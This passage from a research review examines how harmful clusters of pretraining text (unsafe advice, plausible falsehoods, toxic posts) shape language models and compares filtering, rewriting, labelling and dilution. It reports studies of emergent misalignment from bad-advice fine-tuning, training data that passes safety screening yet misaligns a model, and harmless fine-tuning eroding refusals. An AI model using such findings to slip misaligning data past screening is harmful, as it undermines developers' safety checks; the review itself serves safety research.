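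They also point out that adding up the scores of single documents doesn't give the effect of removing them as a group. If a pocket contains 4,000 pages that repeat the same falsehood, removing any one of them may change nothing, because the model still learns it from the other 3,999. Each page could then have a low score even though the group has a large effect.

The closest test on bad advice comes from fine-tuning. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used some of the wrong-advice sets that OpenAI researchers had written with GPT-4o. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard gave a randomly chosen bad example a worse score than a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence scores. So a classifier can sometimes recognise bad advice. But a language model had written these answers to be wrong, and advice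 from a well-meaning person who leaves out a safety step may be much harder to spot.

Recognising bad advice was also not enough to predict which examples did the most damage. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on bad career advice alone, then repeated the training with a fifth of the examples removed:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
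| The fifth with the most influence | About 40% |
| The fifth with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | About 45% |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

Influence scores predicted the effect of removal better than harm scores did, though the improvement from removing the worst fifth was only about five percentage points. Scores from one model were somewhat useful for others, but less so than each model's own scores. A small trial model may therefore give only a rough guide to which pages will affect the final model.

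*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Scoring pages by a model's internal activity

An approach that takes less compute is to score each page using a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The score measures how strongly the activations point in a direction linked to a trait such as malice, much like the harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues gave to requests.

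Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how this simple score relates to influence functions. They start from the influence formula but replace the single answer with the strength of the trait, which makes the result depend less on the wording of one answer. They then simplify it in stages:

1. Leave out H, and also the terms that link a change on one text to a change on another. What remains is v · g, where v is the trait's direction and g is the gradient with respect to the activations.
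2. Replace g with the difference between the activations for the training example's answer and those for the answer the model would have given itself.
3. Leave out the model's own answer, so that it no longer has to write one. The score is then v · a, where a stands for the example's activations.

Each simplification saves time and loses information. The last score, for example, can be high for text that the model would have produced anyway, which would teach it little. The team timed the methods on 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The last column extends those times to a billion documents:

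| Score | Seconds for 1,000 examples | Hours for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 57 | 16,000 |
| Difference from the model's own answer | 142 | 39,000 |
| Influence on the trait | 1,170 | 325,000 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 | 323,000 |

The two slower methods also need an estimate of H, which these times leave out.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on data sets that were half harmful and half harmless, by removing the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuning again. The score based on influence on the trait worked best throughout. The scores that needed less computation did about as well for bad medical advice and extreme opinions, where the examples resembled the behaviour being measured. For wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, the activations-only score sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

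That failure suggests that fluent falsehoods may also be hard to find. A direction for malice is unlikely to detect an arithmetic mistake or a friendly recipe with too little acid, because neither contains malice. A direction for falsehood might work better, but only where the model already has some information that the claim is false.

The method did help with a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2 to 3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5%, chosen by activations alone, kept the score at 0.8 without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions. The harm was small even without this selection, and nobody has shown that the approach works for a pretraining corpus.

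*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict before fine-tuning whether a data set will cause unintended behaviour. It assesses the data set as a whole and leaves the search for individual bad examples to later work. That could be enough to find pockets, since an auditor could treat each topic or cluster as a separate data set.

### Small trial models

The most direct test is to train two small models, one on data that includes the suspicious pages and one on the same data with reliable pages in their place, and compare their answers. This doesn't require judging the suspicious pages beforehand, but it does require someone who knows which answers are dangerous.

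A trial on a random sample of the corpus would not work, because a sample of 1 million documents, or roughly a billion tokens, would contain only about four of the hobby's harmful pages. The developer would have to add all 20,000 hobby pages to the sample. The 4,000 harmful pages would still make up 20% of the hobby's pages, but their share of all the text would rise about a thousandfold, to 0.4%. Such a trial could fairly test the effect on the hobby itself. It would probably exaggerate any spillover, because there would be much less ordinary text to counteract it.

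Evidence on how well small models predict the behaviour of larger ones comes mainly from tests of general ability. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora. Comparing two corpora with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. At small sizes, the probability a model gave to the right answer was often a better predictor than whether it chose that answer. A very small model can't write coherent advice, so a trial for harm could similarly compare the probabilities it gives to a safe and a dangerous continuation.

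A ranking can get 80% of the pairs right and still lead a developer to choose the worst corpus. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined these results and found that no smaller size got more than 89% of the pairs right. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, so a ranking that wrongly put the worst corpus first but was otherwise perfect would get only 24 pairs wrong and score 92%.

The settings of a trial can also reverse its result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a corpus at two similar learning rates, which control the size of each training step. One version was better at the lower rate and the other at the higher rate. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

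change in test loss ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + (η² / 2) g_trainᵀ H g_train

Here η is the learning rate, and g_test and g_train are the gradients for the test text and the training text. The first term measures how well the training text matches the test text. The second depends on the curvature of the test loss and grows faster as η rises, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first. When a small model was trained with a very low learning rate, its ranking of 23 data sets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a larger, carefully tuned model. Those rankings were based on how well the models predicted ordinary text, so a low learning rate may not work for rankings based on harmful answers.

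Test scores also vary by chance between runs. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated runs with a different random start and data order, the scores had a standard deviation of as much as 2 percentage points. A developer would therefore need several runs of each model to detect a small effect.

Testing 50,000 clusters one at a time would be impractical, but developers can test many groups in one training run. To choose a good mix of topics, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models with 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens with different proportions of the 24 topics. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted test results from the proportions. By the usual estimate of training computation, the runs together took about a quarter of the computation needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. A developer could repeat this with 24 suspicious groups in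 place of the topics, and predict the probability of dangerous answers instead of test results. This could show which groups change a model's answers, including groups whose pages no classifier flags.

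## Is it better to remove the pockets, dilute them or label them?

Removing pages about a dangerous subject works well for keeping a model ignorant of it. Rewriting harmful pages has worked better than removing them for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The best-supported remedy for false or dangerous advice is to replace it with accurate text on the same subject, though most of the evidence comes from small models or fine-tuning. Warning labels do little against falsehoods that sound plausible.

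### What harm filters take out

Developers already filter for harm, but mainly for kinds that are easy to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to filtering, from word lists to toxicity classifiers. Recent reports tended to describe their filters vaguely or not at all. The researchers then tried seven filters on about 500,000 English pages from Common Crawl. They matched the people named on those pages to a database that records gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. These are the results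 for three of the filters:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The word list and the classifier removed mentions of women about two to three times as often as mentions of men. Part of this gap comes from pornography, which the word list is meant to catch. Pornographic actor was the occupation that filters removed most often among Western women. The study found no consistent gap by origin. It covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so it can't show how much text by or about ordinary members of these groups is removed.

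Quality filters were a poor substitute for harm filters. One quality filter, which favoured pages that resemble popular links on Reddit, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so the flagged sentences' share of the text would rise by about a quarter. The harm filters also differed in what they flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. None of the seven filters screens for bad advice.

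### Removing a whole subject

A filter built for one subject can keep most knowledge of it out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter dropped every page that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which removed about 8% of the main corpus. For the last stage of training, another version used a classifier to keep harmless pages that the term list would have removed.

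The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the removed subject when they had no answer options. Their scores outside biology showed no clear loss. They also strongly resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they used it well. This kind of filtering therefore gives little protection against harmful pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web.

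In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole pages, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Their models either read the medical tokens without learning to predict them or were given a blank in their place. For the same loss of medical ability, this harmed the models' ability in biology less than removing whole pages did. The effect of filtering tokens also grew with model size. An ordinary model could match the 1.8-billion-parameter filtered model at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole pages were removed.

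Both experiments removed true text along with any false text. This makes sense for weapons, but not for a disease or a hobby that people will ask about anyway. When Rathi and Radford asked their token-filtered models common health questions, the answers were about ten times less correct than an ordinary model's. A pocket of bad advice needs a narrower filter that removes the wrong claims and keeps the rest. Token filtering could in principle blank out a false comment under an accurate article, but their classifiers recognised medical words regardless of whether the claims were true.

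O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small number of documents. A general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can show it even after filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Bad advice involves both specific claims, such as "This salsa needs no lemon juice", and general tendencies, such as a habit of skipping safety steps.

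For specific claims, the experiments with planted text show roughly what a perfect filter would achieve, because their comparison models trained without the falsehoods. Real filters make mistakes. In the opening hobby example, a filter that catches 80% of the dangerous pages and wrongly removes 1% of the sound ones would cut the local share of dangerous pages from 20% to about 5%. If the dangerous advice is politely worded and the filter catches only 5% of it, the share would still be about 19%.

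Developers who can't reliably label harmful text can instead confine what a model learns from it to certain parameters and then delete those parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one such method that still worked when researchers had identified only half of the harmful samples. The method is also meant to remove dangerous knowledge, so it would not replace bad advice with sound advice.

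### Does some toxic text make a model safer?

Removing toxic text could leave a model less able to recognise it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues removed the 9% of The Pile that a classifier rated most toxic. On this corpus, filtering reduced a combined measure of toxic and biased output by about 18%, but reduced the model's ability to identify toxic text by only about 1%.

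Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case against full removal in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4, which they treated as clean, and varied the share of added posts from the forum 4chan from 0 to 25% of the text. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so a shortage of clean text can't explain the results.

They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests:

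| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every detoxification treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training text, and rose again beyond that.

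Strong steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between models whose predictions worsened by similar amounts. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss on ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88 and left it with a toxicity score of 19.8. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 2.85 and left it with a score of 8.2. The 4chan model's lower toxicity is therefore not just a result of stronger steering.

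Li and colleagues explain this with the idea of entanglement. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions for, so some concepts must share. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

In a toy network with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others. Adding more examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity has a more distinct direction, suppressing it should interfere less with other features.

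The experiment has several limits. The models were small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and 10% is more than twice the share of toxic text that Mendu and colleagues estimated for web corpora. The 4chan text improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning on good answers by less than two points. In a test with prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, with strong steering, the 4chan model answered 38.5% of harmful requests and the clean model answered 46%. The test used only 200 prompts, so that difference could be due to chance.

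The experiment also covered only toxic posts. These have a recognisable tone, so a model can represent toxicity as a direction in its activations, and a developer can steer the model away from it. A recipe with too little acid to be safe can sound as friendly as any other, so there is no reason to expect that adding more unsafe recipes would make the model's cooking advice easier to correct.

### Rewriting harmful pages

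Developers can instead keep the information in a harmful page and change how the page presents it. Maini and colleagues used the scores described earlier, from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite unsafe pages as lessons, conversations or other formats that explain the danger. One page was just a caption for a photograph of a lynching, and the model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what had happened and why it was wrong.

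For pages with scores of 4 or 5, they also wrote dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. They then turned the dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, and they call these articles moral education.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text and gave them all ordinary safety training. At that point every version refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can wear away safety training, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with:

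| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse than no filtering. Rewriting helped modestly, and most of the gain came from the refusals and moral education. These teach a model how to respond to a harmful request, so the table isn't evidence that rewriting would correct a false belief about a disease.

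In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same rewritten text at different points. Under ordinary use, the safest base models were those trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and given the rewritten text after that. Models trained only on safe pages throughout were the least safe. They also answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for models that had the rewritten text from the start. This fits the idea that removing pages also removes facts, but the model that got the rewritten text after 60% of pretraining did no better, at 5.8%.

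O'Brien and colleagues, however, attacked variants of Maini's filtered models with harmful fine-tuning and found that the variants did not consistently resist it better than the unfiltered models.

Unsafe advice is also harder to rewrite than a hateful page, because the rewriting model has to detect the error. If it misses that a salsa recipe has too little acid, it may turn a casual blog post into a clear, confident lesson with the same mistake.

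Maini and colleagues also propose that anyone who releases a corpus publish a safety report card with it. The card shows how many pages received each safety score and how many times phrases linked to 14 kinds of harm occur per million tokens. The cards would make corpora easier to compare, but they give averages for a corpus or its main parts, and averages hide pockets of harmful content. Adding the same scores for each topic, website group and language would make the cards much more useful for finding those pockets.

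### Labelling harmful text

Labeling keeps the text in the corpus but marks it, so that the model can learn to treat it differently. The best result comes from harm tags, which Maini and colleagues inserted at random points in unsafe pages but never in safe ones. The tags were copies of a special marker and added about 5% to each unsafe page's length. The model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. As it wrote an answer, a search program compared several possible continuations and dropped the half that the marker was most likely to follow.

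With all the other measures in place, this reduced the attack success rate after the mathematics training from 20.0% to about 8%. Adding the tags only in fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%. In the later timing experiments, Sam and colleagues found that this kind of steering, unlike the other measures, worked best when the tags were present from the start of pretraining. Part of the protection comes from the search program, so someone who downloads the model and runs it in the usual way would lose that part.

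Simpler labels had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that mark training text with its toxicity, then asked the models for text marked non-toxic. Their toxicity was about half that of the model trained on clean text on one test (22.0 and 19.0, against 41.4), but only slightly lower on the other (28.3 and 30.1, against 31.2).

Labels that warn of falsehoods did worse. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of their invented documents saying the document was false, and one version listed exactly which parts were false. After fine-tuning on these documents, the model believed the most absurd claims less often but the plausible ones about as much as before. The same model could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly. The only label that worked for every kind of claim was an instruction, in training conversations, to pretend that the false information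 was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer repeated the claims.

This is discouraging for health misinformation, which is often plausible. Harm tags may have worked better because the search program acts on them directly, whereas a warning notice works only if the model learns less from the text that follows. The two experiments also differed in model size, training stage and type of harm, so they are only loosely comparable.

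Another option is to label text with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, models are trained on pages with their web addresses for the first 90% of training and on the text alone for the last 10%, so that they can work without addresses afterwards. Neither this paper nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with reliable and unreliable sources tested whether a source label makes a model give less dangerous advice.

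### Adding accurate text

Dilution can mean adding harmless text on any subject or adding accurate text on the same subject. Only the second lowers the hobby's local share of harmful pages, which would stay at exactly 20% even if a developer added a billion pages about football. To reduce it to 5% without removing anything, the developer would need 60,000 more accurate pages about the hobby, or would have to include each of the existing 16,000 between four and five times.

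The regression model from earlier shows the same difference. The table starts from the earlier example, with 100 documents about the hobby (20 of them dangerous) and 900 sound documents on other subjects, and adds 300 more sound documents:

| Subject of the 300 extra documents | Dangerous advice on the hobby | Dangerous advice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| Other subjects | 18.2% | 0.1% |
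| The hobby | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Adding text on other subjects teaches the model that bad advice is unusual in general, but the model still expects bad advice when the subject is the hobby. Weakening that link requires sound text about the hobby itself.

Experiments consistently show that adding unrelated text can leave a local problem in place. Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved well on ordinary questions but badly on questions that contained a cue from the bad data. Slocum and colleagues mixed each set of 40,000 false documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helped to stop the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations, but the model still believed it. Similarly, in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), further training to make a model less toxic reduced the toxic text it produced unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit it.

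There is less evidence on adding accurate text about the same topic. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that when everyone repeats a myth in the same form, accurate text would have to outnumber it. *DATE-LM* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on true and corrupted facts together. The model then gave far more corrupted answers. It gave no more correct ones, probably because it could already recall many of the true facts.

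A failed attempt to teach models false information suggests that added text must also be of good quality. O'Brien and colleagues tried to suppress models' knowledge of dangerous biology further than filtering did by adding deliberately wrong text about it. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the wrong text often improved filtered models' scores on the subject. The team suspects this happened because it altered each document separately, so the documents didn't add up to a consistent false account. Corrections that a developer generates one page at a time could have the same weakness.

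The planted-text experiments did not settle whether the effect of harmful text depends on its share of the training data or on the number of harmful pages. If the share determines the effect, diluting harmful pages with accurate ones can achieve the same result as removing them. If the number matters more, only removal would help much.

### Three cases

The best choice depends on how much sound text exists on the subject and whether anyone can identify the harmful part:

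| Pocket | Removal | Labels | Accurate text on the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby forum with dangerous advice | Helps if an expert can identify the dangerous pages | Warnings probably have little effect | Best supported, but only indirectly |
| Language dominated by one publisher | May leave too little text | Source labels are plausible, with no evidence on harm | Most promising, with weak evidence |
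| Health topic with much false text | Helps for false pages, but not for the whole subject | Little effect on plausible claims | Best supported |

For the hobby forum, the evidence favours removing the pages that an expert judges dangerous and replacing them with sound ones. Deleting the whole forum would also delete its good advice, and people would still ask the model about the hobby. Where pages lack only a safety step, an expert could write the step and a language model could add it to thousands of pages. None of the experiments above used a real forum, so a developer should first compare small models trained with and without the change.

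No remedy has strong support for pockets concentrated in particular languages. Where biblical websites supply most of the documents in a language, a model might not learn that language well without them. In Chinese, state wording has spread across so many unrelated sites that removing the state's own pages would miss most of it. An easier first step is to limit how many copies of the same passage stay in the corpus, which reduces a publisher's weight without removing its point of view.

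Independent text about the same subjects would probably help more, and some of it could come from other languages. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents in English repeated the claims about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so accurate information might carry over too, although the model was large and those languages are widely spoken. But in the experiment with Chinese state news, the effect was much weaker in most other languages, so a developer would do better to translate the added text than to leave it in English.

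The most relevant evidence is from the health topic. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts made far fewer false assertions than models trained on the false ones, which suggests that replacing false text with accurate text on the same subject can work. The correction has to fix misleading wording as well as wrong figures, because Tian and Rizoiu found that the wording alone could produce false assertions. Jia and colleagues' results on disputed medical claims suggest that changing the balance of documents for and against a claim could also help. Removing false pages should help too, as long as the filter keeps pages that quote a myth to rebut it.

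Direct questions are not enough to check whether the repair worked. In their game with capital cities, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model could state a fact correctly when asked directly, yet still lean towards the false answer when making decisions. A developer who has corrected the text about a vaccine should therefore also ask the model to plan a vaccination schedule or summarise the advice for a parent.
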